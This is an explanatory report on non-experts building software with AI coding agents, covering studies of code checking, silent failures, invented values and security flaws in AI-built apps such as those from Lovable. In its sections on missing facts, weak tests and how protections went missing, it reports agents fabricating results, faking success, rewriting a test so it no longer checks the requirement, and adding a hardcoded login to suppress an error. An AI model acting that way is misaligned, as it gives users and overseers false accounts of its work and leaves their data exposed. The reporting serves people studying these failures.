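If practice is what matters, a software manager who stopped programming years ago may check AI-generated code less often than an amateur who still writes scripts every week. This fits Anthropic's finding that having a software job made little difference to success. But building more apps in the same way may not teach the treasurer to check them, since neither the hours people spent on vibe coding nor how long they had been doing it was clearly related to how often they checked.

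The regression does not prove that practice causes better checking, because careful people may simply like writing code by hand. Practice and profession are also hard to separate, because about half the professionals spent 11 or more hours a week coding without AI, while nearly half the non-developers spent none. The estimates are also imprecise. After the adjustment, professionals' odds of checking more often could have been anywhere from 0.83 to 2.34 times those of non-developers, so professional training may still have an effect. No single factor significantly predicted giving up on incomprehensible code, although the groups had differed most on that habit.

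### How professionals keep an agent under control

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience.

The developers exercised much of their control before the agent wrote any code. Eleven of the 13 were building new features, and all eleven either wrote the plan themselves or revised the agent's draft. Two of the plans had at least 70 steps, but the developers never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across the whole group was about two steps per prompt. One developer described a new scoring feature in three steps and told the agent to do only the first. Small changes are easier to check because there are fewer places to look when something breaks.

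Nine developers, all working in areas they knew, reviewed every change the agent made. They read diffs, ran tests and tried the program. One had the agent write tests for each change. Some used version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code, so they could undo a bad change.

Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and behaved more like the treasurer. They described what they wanted, let the agent take the lead and judged its work largely by the program's output, without necessarily reading the code. But they were suspicious of the agent's decisions and knew enough about programming to recognise which ones to question. Two refused to let it install extra software packages. Another tracked down faulty code with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs.

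The survey answers were similar. Twenty-three people said agents were unsuitable for producing finished code without checks or changes, and five said they were suitable. Nobody thought an agent could replace human decision-making. Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents from people active on AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the respondents were hardly hostile to AI. But only 6% of those invited replied, so they may not represent professionals in general.

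The study's title may already be out of date. Huang and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2025, just before the new models that Fowler regards as a turning point. By May 2026 Willison had stopped reviewing every line of code. Professionals may now read less code than the 13 in the study did, though that doesn't mean they have stopped planning or testing.

A non-expert builder could copy some of this without reading code. The treasurer can ask for one change at a time, write down the result she expects before asking, and check the same few members after every change. She would find it harder to judge a request to install a package, because she has no basis for refusing.

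Beginners do not always adopt such habits on their own. Gama, Calegario and colleagues (2025), in *Can you feel the vibes?*, observed 31 Brazilian undergraduates, including students of film, design and literature, at a one-day vibe-coding event. The teams produced working demonstrations in about nine hours, but Gama and colleagues also saw uneven code that needed rework and little use of core software engineering practices. The students did not ask the mentors for technical help. An event that ends with a presentation gives people little reason to check what the audience won't see, so the students might have taken more care with an app that other people depended on.

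### Looking for errors on purpose

People who do check can still miss errors. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave marketing and sales staff good reasons to look for them. None had professional experience in programming or data science, but all used marketing data at work at least once a month.

In the first study, ten people assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data for a fictional television company. An AI model had written and run the code. The participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which Virk and Liu had checked against the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. Base pay was $8, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus.

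All ten people still overlooked some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. No flaw was reliably caught by everyone, and many were spotted by only one person. In one task, the AI had to estimate how sales would change at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. People could find that flaw by comparing the answer with the question, without knowing any statistics.

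Domain expertise did not reliably help either. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most participants did not object, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. They were better at spotting visible mistakes than at noticing omissions. The treasurer has the same difficulty with mid-season resignations, because she forgot to mention the rule for them and no screen in her app shows it.

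Some participants also objected to things that were not wrong. One thought the AI should have used more data to test its model than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice. A builder who acts on an objection like this could ask the agent to fix something that already works.

Virk and Liu then tried to make the flaws easier to see. They recruited another 18 people and divided each explanation into numbered steps. For half the tasks, each person also saw two alternatives to every step. Eight of nine people noticed the problem with the price range when they saw only the steps, but only four of nine did when they also saw the alternatives. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, although the extra flaws people found had little to do with them. With nine people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the result for the price range at least suggests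 that a clearer layout can help with simple mistakes.

These studies are small and used an old model, Llama 3.1. The participants also judged written accounts of an analysis, whereas the treasurer can try out her app. Virk and Liu did not show the same analyses to professional analysts, so nobody knows how many of the flaws an expert would have caught. Still, the participants had been warned, paid and told to look for mistakes, and most builders at home have none of these reasons to be careful.

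A much larger experiment planted errors deliberately, but its participants were learning to program. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a small program to an AI model, which wrote the code. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system tried to add a realistic bug, such as counting each negative number twice, before showing it to the student. If the code failed because of the prompt or the model's answer, the student saw it unchanged. Students could then run the tests, see which case failed, and either edit the code or send the model another prompt.

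When the first code students received contained a planted bug, about 68% of them started by editing it. Of those who did, 92% got the program working before they sent another prompt. The typical repair changed only four characters. When the first code failed without a planted bug, students were more likely to prompt again, and only 43% of those new prompts produced code that would pass the tests. Planted bugs were bound to be easier in one respect, because the system added them only after the model had produced a correct program. Even so, the contrast suggests that beginners can often fix a small mistake but have more trouble when the AI has misunderstood the task or they have described it badly.

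The experiment provides much less evidence about whether they would have noticed the errors on their own, because the course had warned them to expect mistakes and the hidden tests showed them when the program was wrong. The treasurer has no such tests for her club's fee rules unless she or somebody else first works out the right answers.

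## Programs that run and give wrong answers

The Auckland students could see that their programs were wrong because a hidden test failed, but a builder gets no such warning when a program fails silently.

A few lines of code are enough to produce a silent failure. American workplace safety rules require a scaffold to support its own weight and at least four times the heaviest load anyone intends to put on it. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, a study of AI-written safety tools for building sites, gives the example of a calculator that uses a safety factor of 2 instead of 4. In Python, a common programming language, it might look like this:

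```python
def planks_are_safe(workers, weight_each, plank_strength):
    load = workers * weight_each
    return plank_strength >= 2 * load
```

Suppose a foreman uses AI to build a program that checks whether scaffold planks are strong enough. Leaving aside the scaffold's own weight, the rule requires planks to hold four times the load, but the program multiplies the load by 2. For two workers of 180 pounds each, the planks must hold 1,440 pounds, yet the program approves any that can hold 720 or more. If the foreman tests it with a 500-pound plank and a 2,000-pound plank, it correctly rejects the first and approves the second. It is wrong only for planks between 720 and 1,440 pounds, and nothing prompts him to try one. No error message appears, because multiplying by 2 is as valid an instruction as multiplying by 4.

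### Missing facts and invented values

When a request leaves out a fact that the program needs, such as the date on which to calculate a member's age, the agent can ask for it, stop, or choose a value itself. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, though many turns presumably needed none.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a necessary fact is missing. In some tasks, the correct edit depended on a random value in a file that the researchers withheld. Agents usually produced wrong work rather than unfinished work, because they guessed the value or made up the file. Some models reported in every trial that they were blocked, and others never did. In another test, models had to update code for four invented software libraries.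 Without the relevant rules, no model finished the job in 154 attempts. With the rules in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine of the 12 requirements.

An agent may also make up a result when it can't get the data. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes tasks in which a data service refused access. In 17% to 50% of runs, depending on the model and the software running it, two small open models still wrote a results file, which they had to make up because they had no data. When the researchers added a layer that changed how the error reached the models, both reported the problem in all 12 runs and fabricated nothing. These percentages are rough because each model was given only six tasks. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents that could not recover from a mistake also commonly faked success instead of reporting failure.

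Leaving out a rule can be even harder to notice than leaving out a number. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, with and without the restrictions on what they were allowed to do, such as which information was off limits. The agents finished 77.0% of runs with the full instructions and 77.5% without the restrictions, but every finished run in the second group broke the unstated restrictions. Agents can hardly obey rules they were never given, so this is little evidence against the models. But a forgotten rule may have no effect on whether the job appears finished. The treasurer, for example, never said who may see the members' addresses, and her app works without such a rule.

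### Misread rules

AI can write an incorrect rule into a program even when the request is precise. One request in Uddin's study cited the exact paragraph of the regulations on protecting trenches from cave-ins. That paragraph requires a protective system unless the trench is entirely in stable rock, or is less than five feet deep and a competent person finds no sign of a possible cave-in. The AI-written script used depth limits that are not in the regulations, and it approved entry to an unprotected ten-foot trench in ordinary soil.

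A model can also identify the rule correctly but write code that doesn't follow it. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) asked models to turn plain-language trading instructions into programs, then ran each program beside a correct one on the same Bitcoin price data and compared what the two did every 15 minutes. In one kind of error, the program should have set its stop (the price at which it should sell to limit a loss) from the purchase price, but it kept recalculating the stop from the latest price.

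Wang and colleagues tested understanding separately from coding by giving models a menu of building blocks and asking them to pick out the ones in the instructions. Three cheaper models did this almost perfectly. Yet among 1,767 working programs for which the model had identified every block correctly, 79% behaved differently from the correct program in more than a tenth of the periods when either program was trading. So if the agent tells the treasurer that members aged 65 or over will pay £20, she knows that it has read the rule correctly, but she still doesn't know whether the code applies it.

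### Errors that the program hides

Some errors are unavoidable, such as a lost connection to the database. Well-written code catches the error and tells somebody. But code can also catch the error and carry on as though nothing had happened. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives an example that, adapted to the club's app, looks like this:

```python
def record_payment(payment):
    try:
        database.save(payment)
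    except Exception:
        log("save failed")
    return "Payment recorded"
```

The program tries to save the payment. If that fails, it writes a note in a log that the treasurer may not know exists, but still displays "Payment recorded". She might find out only when a member who has paid complains about getting a reminder.

Parris used an automatic scanner to look for such patterns in 955 files from code changes by AI agents and 955 human-written files, matched for programming language and size. The scanner raised 0.435 serious warnings per AI-written file, 1.8 times the 0.242 per human-written file, and the AI-written files had more in all three languages. The clearest gap was in error handling, where AI-written code failed 263 checks and human-written code failed 185. Human-written code did worse at supervising background tasks.

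This evidence is only suggestive. Parris designed the scanner to find patterns already suspected in AI-written code, and a warning doesn't prove that the program ever failed. The two sets of files may also have come from different kinds of software, and an earlier comparison of 600 files found almost no difference in Python. Parris suggests that training encourages hidden errors because human raters mark down a crash more heavily than a wrong result, but comparing finished files can't test that explanation.

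Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, provide some evidence that error handling affects how well agents can extend code later. They asked agents to extend code written by either a person or an agent. Agents usually did worse with agent-written code, by up to 13 percentage points, and differences in checking inputs and handling errors were among the best predictors of these failures. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) similarly found that when an agent doesn't notice a mistake, it bases its later work on it.

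### Tests that check only the easy case

The faulty scaffold calculator would pass tests that use the 500-pound and 2,000-pound planks. If the agent bases the tests on the same misreading as the code, a test may even pass only when the program wrongly approves a 720-pound plank.

An agent can also weaken a good test. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes a test that required a program to reject missing inputs with a particular error. Instead, the program failed later, when it tried to subtract one missing value from another. The agent rewrote the test to expect this accidental failure, so the test no longer checked whether the program rejected missing inputs.

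Tests are much better at stopping known errors from returning than at catching new ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of silent failures in one live AI system, which had thousands of tests and hundreds of other automatic checks. The tests and checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, but they stopped 87% of them from recurring.

### 450 safety scripts

Uddin measured silent failures in the kind of software that a non-expert might ask for. Of the scripts that ran, 45% were wrong, but this is not an estimate of how often current systems fail:

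- The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were small and are now old.
- Each model had one attempt at each request, with no correction or follow-up.
- A standing instruction told the models to fill in missing information with realistic test values and forbade scripts that asked the user for input.
- Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the scripts from its own knowledge of the safety regulations, without the text in front of it.

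Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the 150 requests, 50 each in the voice of a safety manager, a foreman and a worker. No construction workers took part. The safety manager cited regulations, the foreman was in a hurry, and the worker left out important measurements. Each of the three models answered every request, which produced 450 Python scripts. Uddin ran the scripts in an isolated environment and gave the judge each request with its code and output.

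Two software developers also graded 90 of the scripts. They agreed closely with each other and with the AI judge, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that all three applied the marking guide consistently, but neither developer was a safety specialist, so they could all have been wrong about the regulations.

The judge found invented safety values in 64.7% of scripts for the safety manager's requests, 82.0% for the foreman's and 87.3% for the worker's. The instruction to fill in missing values probably raised all three figures, but it can't explain the differences between them because it was the same for everyone. The worker's requests were written to leave out more information, so the result doesn't show that informal language itself causes errors. Even the safety manager's requests, which named the regulation and the calculation,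 gave no measurements from the site.

### What "it runs" is worth as evidence

Of the 450 scripts, 384 ran, and the 66 that did not were counted as incorrect. The judge rated 210 of the 384 as correct. The other 174, or 45% of the scripts that ran, were wrong.

Suppose a foreman picks one of the 450 scripts at random. Before he runs it, the chance that it is correct is 47% (210 of 450). If it runs, the chance rises to only 55% (210 of 384). The increase is small because 174 of the 240 incorrect scripts (72.5%) ran, as did all 210 correct ones.

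| Model | Ran, out of 150 | Ran and correct | Correct, of all scripts | Correct, of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 66 | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 62 | 41% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 82 | 55% | 59% |

A successful run was the strongest evidence of a correct answer when the script came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose scripts failed to run most often. GPT-4o-mini's scripts nearly always ran, so a successful run was very weak evidence that the answer was right. The same will be true of any model that rarely produces broken code. A better model's programs may well be more likely to be correct, but if they all run, a successful run adds no evidence that any particular one is correct.

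### Why a second attempt may repeat the mistake

If the treasurer distrusts a calculation, she could ask the agent to build it again and see whether the two versions agree. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows why agreement may be misleading. Mehta gave four models 50 reported bugs from five established Python projects, with five attempts at each bug, and checked the fixes with the projects' tests.

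GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes worked. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five fixes failed. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, all five would fail on about 5.5% of bugs (0.56⁵), or roughly three of the 50. Each of the other models also had many bugs that it fixed either every time or never.

Some bugs are harder than others, which explains part of this, but the agents also tended to repeat the same misreading. In one case, a library for astronomers silently converted data into a different type, and the correct repair was to remove the conversion. Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept the conversion and added a warning, and all five of its attempts failed. GPT-5 misread the bug report in the same way and also failed five times.

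Mehta's statistical evidence for repeated misreadings is less convincing than this example. Failed fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, but any two attempts to repair the same code would probably be somewhat similar.

Asking a different model helps only some of the time. On seven bugs, at least three of the four models submitted a fix on every attempt and never got it right. On another 16, only one model failed this way, so a second model might have exposed the errors. No model solved eight of the bugs. Mohammadi and colleagues found that different models' failures matched even more closely when they renamed the parts of a well-known library so that models could no longer rely on what they had memorised. In 66 of 70 attempts, models from seven families passed the same 24 of 79 tests and failed the rest.

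Simple prompts did not help much either. When Mehta told the models to explain the bug before changing any code, GPT-5's success rate rose from 44% to 46% and Claude's stayed at 65%. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first left its rate at 44%, though the number of bugs it consistently got wrong fell from 19 to 16. Mehta tested older models in a basic agent system, so newer ones may respond better. If a second attempt disagrees with the first, the treasurer still learns that at least one of them is wrong.

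### What late-2026 models do better

In their October 2026 trading experiment, Wang and colleagues measured silent failure directly in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. It attempted 200 of the tasks, and every program ran. 57.5% of the programs behaved exactly as intended. Another 27.5% failed silently, which the researchers defined as matching the correct program in fewer than 90% of the periods when either was trading. The remaining 15% had smaller deviations. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4-mini got 8.5% exactly right and failed silently on 71%, while a Claude Haiku model got 4% exactly right and failed silently on 82%.

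The cheaper models did worse when a program had to keep track of a value for a long time, and Opus 5.5 did not. This is a clear improvement, but the models also differ in size and price, so the gap does not measure only progress over time. Opus 5.5 also helped write the reference materials, which may have favoured it. Trading programs are a severe test, because one mistimed sale can affect every later decision. The club's fee rule is much simpler, so the 27.5% failure rate probably does not apply to it.

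The experiment also raises a doubt about using a model as judge. Claude Sonnet 4 read the instructions and the code, and approved all 55 of Opus 5.5's silent failures, though it rejected all seven programs that implemented a completely different strategy. Uddin's judge was a different model and could also see each script's output, but it may have missed such errors too.

Missing information remains a large problem for current models. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 real software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every acceptance test on 67 jobs. A single missed requirement could fail a job, and some of the other 33 may have failed in ways a user would notice.

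GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, passed 6% of the jobs when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Asking questions helped a great deal, but a quarter of the jobs failed even when the model had every requirement. The simulated client also answered from a complete list of requirements, which the treasurer does not have. If the agent asked her about mid-season resignations, she might have to take the question to the committee.

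### What a domain expert can see in the output

Someone who knows the subject can catch some silent failures without reading code. The trench script printed the soil type, the ten-foot depth and the verdict that no protection was needed. A safety manager who knows the five-foot rule would see at once that this was wrong.

Another of Uddin's scripts reported that the scaffold planks were safe for two people. It used made-up values of 180 pounds for each worker and 500 pounds for the plank's capacity, and it compared the total load with the capacity without a safety factor. The verdict alone would give the foreman nothing to object to, but if he also saw a 360-pound load on a plank with a 500-pound capacity, he could apply the safety-factor rule in his head. People building software this way can therefore make errors easier to catch by having the program show every value it used and which ones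 were assumed.

A script can also reach the right verdict by a faulty method. A third script had to decide whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The regulations require it to withstand 200 pounds of force, regardless of the worker's weight. The script ignored that requirement, compared an invented 70-kilogram worker with an invented rail, and correctly concluded that the rail was too weak. An expert checking only that answer would have found no error, but the script would have approved the same rail for a 50-kilogram worker. An expert who knows that the worker's weight should make no difference could test the script by changing the weight and seeing whether the verdict changed.

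The treasurer can do the same with her app. She can check that changing a member's surname doesn't change the fee, and that a member who is exactly 65 pays £20. She can also compare the app's payments with the club's bank statement, which would reveal a payment the app had failed to save, whatever message it displayed. Her expertise can't help her find an error in a case nobody has tried, or an invented value that never appears on the screen.

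She also has to keep checking the program's output. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, the best detector of silent failures was a person reading the system's output, and *SWE-chat* found that users typically discovered errors only when they inspected the results. But even experts who check can miss problems, as the marketing staff did when they overlooked the effect of holidays on sales.

Domain expertise helps least when every visible answer is correct. The app could charge all 180 members the right fee and still let a stranger download their addresses. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent security failures in AI-written repairs, which tests and AI review were not enough to catch.

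## Security flaws the builder cannot see

A builder usually tests a program by using it as she intends others to use it. The treasurer logs in, opens the membership list and checks the fees. Security depends on how the program responds to people who use it differently, such as a stranger with no account or a member who is curious about the neighbours.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found a login page in a live application that never checked the password. Simplified and moved to the club's app, the code would look like this:

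```python
def log_in(email, password):
    member = database.find_by_email(email)
    # TODO: check the password once the database stores passwords.
    # For now, just log them in.
    start_session(member)
```

The lines beginning with # are comments, which the computer ignores. The agent postponed the password check because the database had nowhere to store passwords yet, and nobody added it later. The app lets the treasurer in when she enters her email address and password, but it would also let in anyone else who typed her email address.

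She could catch this flaw without reading code, by typing a wrong password, but she has little reason to try when the login works. Other flaws never show on any page because the attacker bypasses the pages.

### The Lovable database flaw

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a flaw of this kind. In March 2025, Palmer was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned people's LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. When a page like this loads, the visitor's browser sends requests to the site's database, and the visitor can inspect and change those requests. Palmer changed one to request every record in the users table, and the database returned the email addresses of about 500 people.

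Many sites built with Lovable let the browser send requests directly to a database run by another company, Supabase. This is safe only if the database checks every request against rules about who may read or change each record (row-level security). In the club's database, one rule might let members read their own records, and another might let only the treasurer read all of them. Without these rules, a member's page could look the same, because it requests only that member's details, but the database would send the other 179 records to anyone who requested them.

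Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same trick on the home pages of 1,645 sites in Lovable's showcase. It found badly protected data on 170 of them, or about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, the secret codes that give a program access to paid services. The script did not check pages that require a login, so it may have missed other exposed data.

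In May, Palmer found that he could also add records to Linkable's database. He created one for himself with the payment status "paid", although he hadn't paid. If a stranger could do the same to the club's app, they could join without paying the £40 fee.

Palmer worked for Replit, one of Lovable's competitors, but he was not the only person to find the problem. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that another engineer said he found home addresses, personal debts and API keys on several Lovable sites in 47 minutes.

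The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as CVE-2025-48757. The entry, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks it as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That responsibility is hard to meet for customers who cannot tell whether their data is protected, whoever is legally liable.

### An audit of 200 live applications

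Palmer's script looked for one flaw on one company's sites, whereas Deng and colleagues looked for many kinds of flaw in a wider range of applications. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, such as a settings folder named ".claude", and found 74,800 projects. Removing tutorials, poorly documented projects and very small or very large ones left 38,078. From these they kept the 9,041 applications that an AI had started and in which AI had made at least 90% of the commits and written at least 90% of the lines of code.

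The median application had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, with about eight days between its first and last commits. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of those were live. Deng and colleagues picked 200 of the live ones at random.

Two coding agents each examined every application using two sets of security instructions. Merging duplicates left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each one and tried to prove it by building a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining 1,287 and kept only those both judged exploitable.

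The researchers confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in the 200 applications and rated 65.77% of them as high or critical. Of the applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those 182 was six. Two outside security researchers examined 20 applications without seeing the results and found nothing that the audit had missed.

Three kinds of flaw made up 60% of the total:

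| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Share of vulnerabilities | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | The program does not check whether this person may see or do this | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | The program treats text from outside as an instruction | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failure | The program does not properly check who the person is | 14.8% | 51.5% |

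The login page without a password check is an authentication failure. Linkable's database had broken access control, because it gave people records they had no right to see. In an injection attack, a member of the tennis club could type a few lines of code into the address box. If the app puts that text into its pages unchanged, the treasurer's browser may run the code when she opens the membership list, and the code can then do whatever she is allowed to do in the app.

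Smaller applications had fewer vulnerabilities than larger ones, but a builder still cannot assume that a simple one is safe. Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each, compared with 12.4 for those with more than 20,000 lines. Per thousand lines, the small applications had almost four times as many. This comparison is rough because only 15 of the 200 applications were in the smallest group.

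The 91% figure does not measure how often non-expert builders publish insecure software. Deng and colleagues could tell that AI had written the code, but not how much the person instructing it knew about programming. An experienced engineer who let Claude Code write everything would count the same as the treasurer. All the applications also had public code on GitHub, where technical people are probably over-represented.

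The audit also does not show that AI writes less secure applications than people do, because it had no matched group of human-written ones. Four AI audits per application might find something wrong with most small websites, whoever wrote them. The study lists figures from OWASP, an organisation that tracks web security, in which only 3.74% of applications had broken access control, compared with 64% in the audit. But it warns against comparing them directly because the applications and methods were so different. The audit is much better evidence that serious flaws are common in live AI-written applications than of what AI has added to the problem.

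### How the protections went missing

For each vulnerability, two of the researchers studied the code, its comments and its change history to work out how the flaw got there. This involved some guesswork, since they mostly had to infer what the builder had asked for. They grouped the causes into problems of memory, priorities and knowledge.

Memory problems, in which the agent lost track of a protection, accounted for 160 vulnerabilities (13.5%). In 50 of these, including the missing password check, the agent had marked a task as unfinished or temporary and never returned to it. These 50 made up only 4.2% of all the vulnerabilities, but 90% of them were high or critical in severity. In the other 110, the agent protected one part of the program and neglected another. In one application, it wrote a check for a secret key and applied it to a new set of functions, but left 11 older functions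 open to anyone.

Another 274 vulnerabilities (23.1%) came from putting a working program ahead of a safe one. In one application, the agent got round an error in the login system by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. A builder who pastes error messages into the chat and asks the agent to make them go away could easily end up with a repair like this. Security checks work by blocking actions, and a blocked action can look like a bug to someone testing an app. Removing the check makes the error disappear, so the repair looks successful to the builder.

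The largest group, 752 vulnerabilities (63.4%), came from requirements that nobody recognised or acted on. Most of these were rules that nearly every web application needs but hardly anyone would think to put in a request, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form. In one case, the program put text from another service straight into a web page without making sure that a browser would not run it as code.

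Sometimes the agent left a step to the user, who didn't know about it. One application saved backup copies of its database as files in the project folder. The user published these files on GitHub, including people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced developer would have kept them out of the public copy of the code.

Domain expertise helps with only part of this. The treasurer knows that members must not see each other's phone numbers, and she can say so, but she is much less likely to know that the rule has to apply in the database as well as on the page. If the agent only hides the numbers on the screen, the app will look as she wanted, but anyone who sends the right request may still be able to get them.

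### Tests that use only harmless input

Automatic tests often miss these flaws too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* examined how seven agent systems handled 150 tasks that involved insecure code, such as repairing known vulnerabilities in real software. The researchers checked whether the programs ran and passed the available tests, then used security tools to find remaining weaknesses and reviewed suspicious cases by hand. Of 1,030 usable results, 170 ran and passed the tests but were still insecure.

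In one task, a program built an operating system command partly from text from an outside source, so an attacker could add a second command, for example to delete files. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous step. Its program passed the tests because they contained only harmless text.

Agents left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of the 170 cases and added an inadequate one in 21.2%. In the remaining 30.6%, they introduced a new vulnerability while making the repair. The inadequate protections scored highest on a rough measure of how easily an attacker could exploit them. They may also mislead a builder most, because the agent can truthfully report that it added a security check.

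These numbers do not show how often current agents fail this way, because all seven systems used the old GPT-4o-mini and the researchers chose some of the later tasks to study failures they had already seen. Still, a better model does not change what a test covers. If every test of the club's app logs in as a member and fetches that member's own record, all the tests will pass even if the member can also get everyone else's.

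### Better prompts, models and set-ups

Deng and colleagues also tested what might prevent such flaws. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

The standard version used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, and a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write. Seven other versions each changed one thing. The researchers ran every version three times on each of the 70 flaws, for 1,680 runs in total.

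| Change from the standard version | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Prompt also said the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent had an extra set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt also asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt also asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
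| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production more than halved the rate, and the treasurer could do that without knowing anything about security. It probably helps because the agent cannot otherwise tell whether she wants a demonstration or an app that 180 people will use. The extra security instructions worked about as well overall but made no difference to forgotten tasks, which came back in six of 21 runs with or without them.

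Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance. Deng and colleagues still advise users to ask it to check unfinished tasks, logins, permissions, outside input and secrets before publishing. Such a specific list may work better than a general request, but their experiment tested only a general request.

The detailed technical prompt made things much worse. The researchers think the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. In the Zurich experiment, better prompts were associated with better apps, but the graders looked only at visible features. The two results may be compatible if describing the problem in detail helps but dictating how the agent should solve it can do harm. The treasurer can safely explain who qualifies for the reduced fee, but she should be wary of copying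 technical instructions from somebody else's prompt if she does not understand them.

Moving from Luna to Terra, a stronger model, cut the rate by 13.8 percentage points, but moving from Terra to the still stronger Sol made no real difference. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume they will.

Even the best rate, 11.0%, is only the chance that one particular flaw comes back. Small risks add up across an application, as they do across the formulas in a spreadsheet. If an application had six places where a flaw could occur, each with an independent 11.0% chance, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 50% (1 − 0.89⁶). With the standard prompt, it would be about 83%. These figures are only illustrations, because real flaws are not independent and an AI had already produced each of the experiment's 70 flaws once. The experiment also did not count new flaws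 that the agents introduced elsewhere.

The results also depended partly on chance. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and version, three identical runs did not all give the same result. Two clubs could send the same request to the same agent, and only one might get a secure app.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw came back, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still produced the insecure code, often with a warning or a recommendation instead of a fix. If the warning appears in the chat, the treasurer can ask the agent to fix the problem before she publishes, but she won't see a warning in a code comment because she never opens the files.

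### Safer defaults

Safe defaults, meaning settings that apply unless somebody changes them, protect even people who don't know to ask for security in a prompt. Palmer argues that services like Lovable should make secure settings the default because their users cannot be expected to configure a database correctly.

Lovable first responded with a scan for security problems before users published their sites. According to Albergotti, reporting Palmer's findings, the scan checked only whether a site had turned on its database access controls. It did not check whether the rules were right, so a rule that let everyone read everything could have passed. That April, Lovable told users that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while recommending a human security review for sensitive data.

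Alex Stamos, then head of security at the company SentinelOne, told Albergotti that it is safer to keep visitors from contacting the database and have the application work out what each person may see and fetch only that. He compared this to delivering people's mail instead of letting them into the post office to look for it. The design takes more work, and the application can still get the permissions wrong, but a missing database rule no longer exposes everything directly.

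The problem still existed in late 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), a German report, describes an analysis by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. They found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in.

Many websites are supposed to show some of their data to everyone, such as a list of products, so that figure is not a count of leaks. More worryingly, 7,403 of the projects sent records containing email addresses, though some of those may also have been public contact details. Other cases, such as a forum that exposed more than 80,000 user profiles, are hard to explain as intentional. The analysis used a different method and a much broader sample than Palmer's, so comparing the two cannot show whether the problem has become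 more or less common.

The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that Lovable has also worked with the security company Aikido to offer automated penetration testing, in which software attacks an app to look for weaknesses. This should catch more than a scan that only checks whether a rule exists, though builders still have to use it and fix what it finds.

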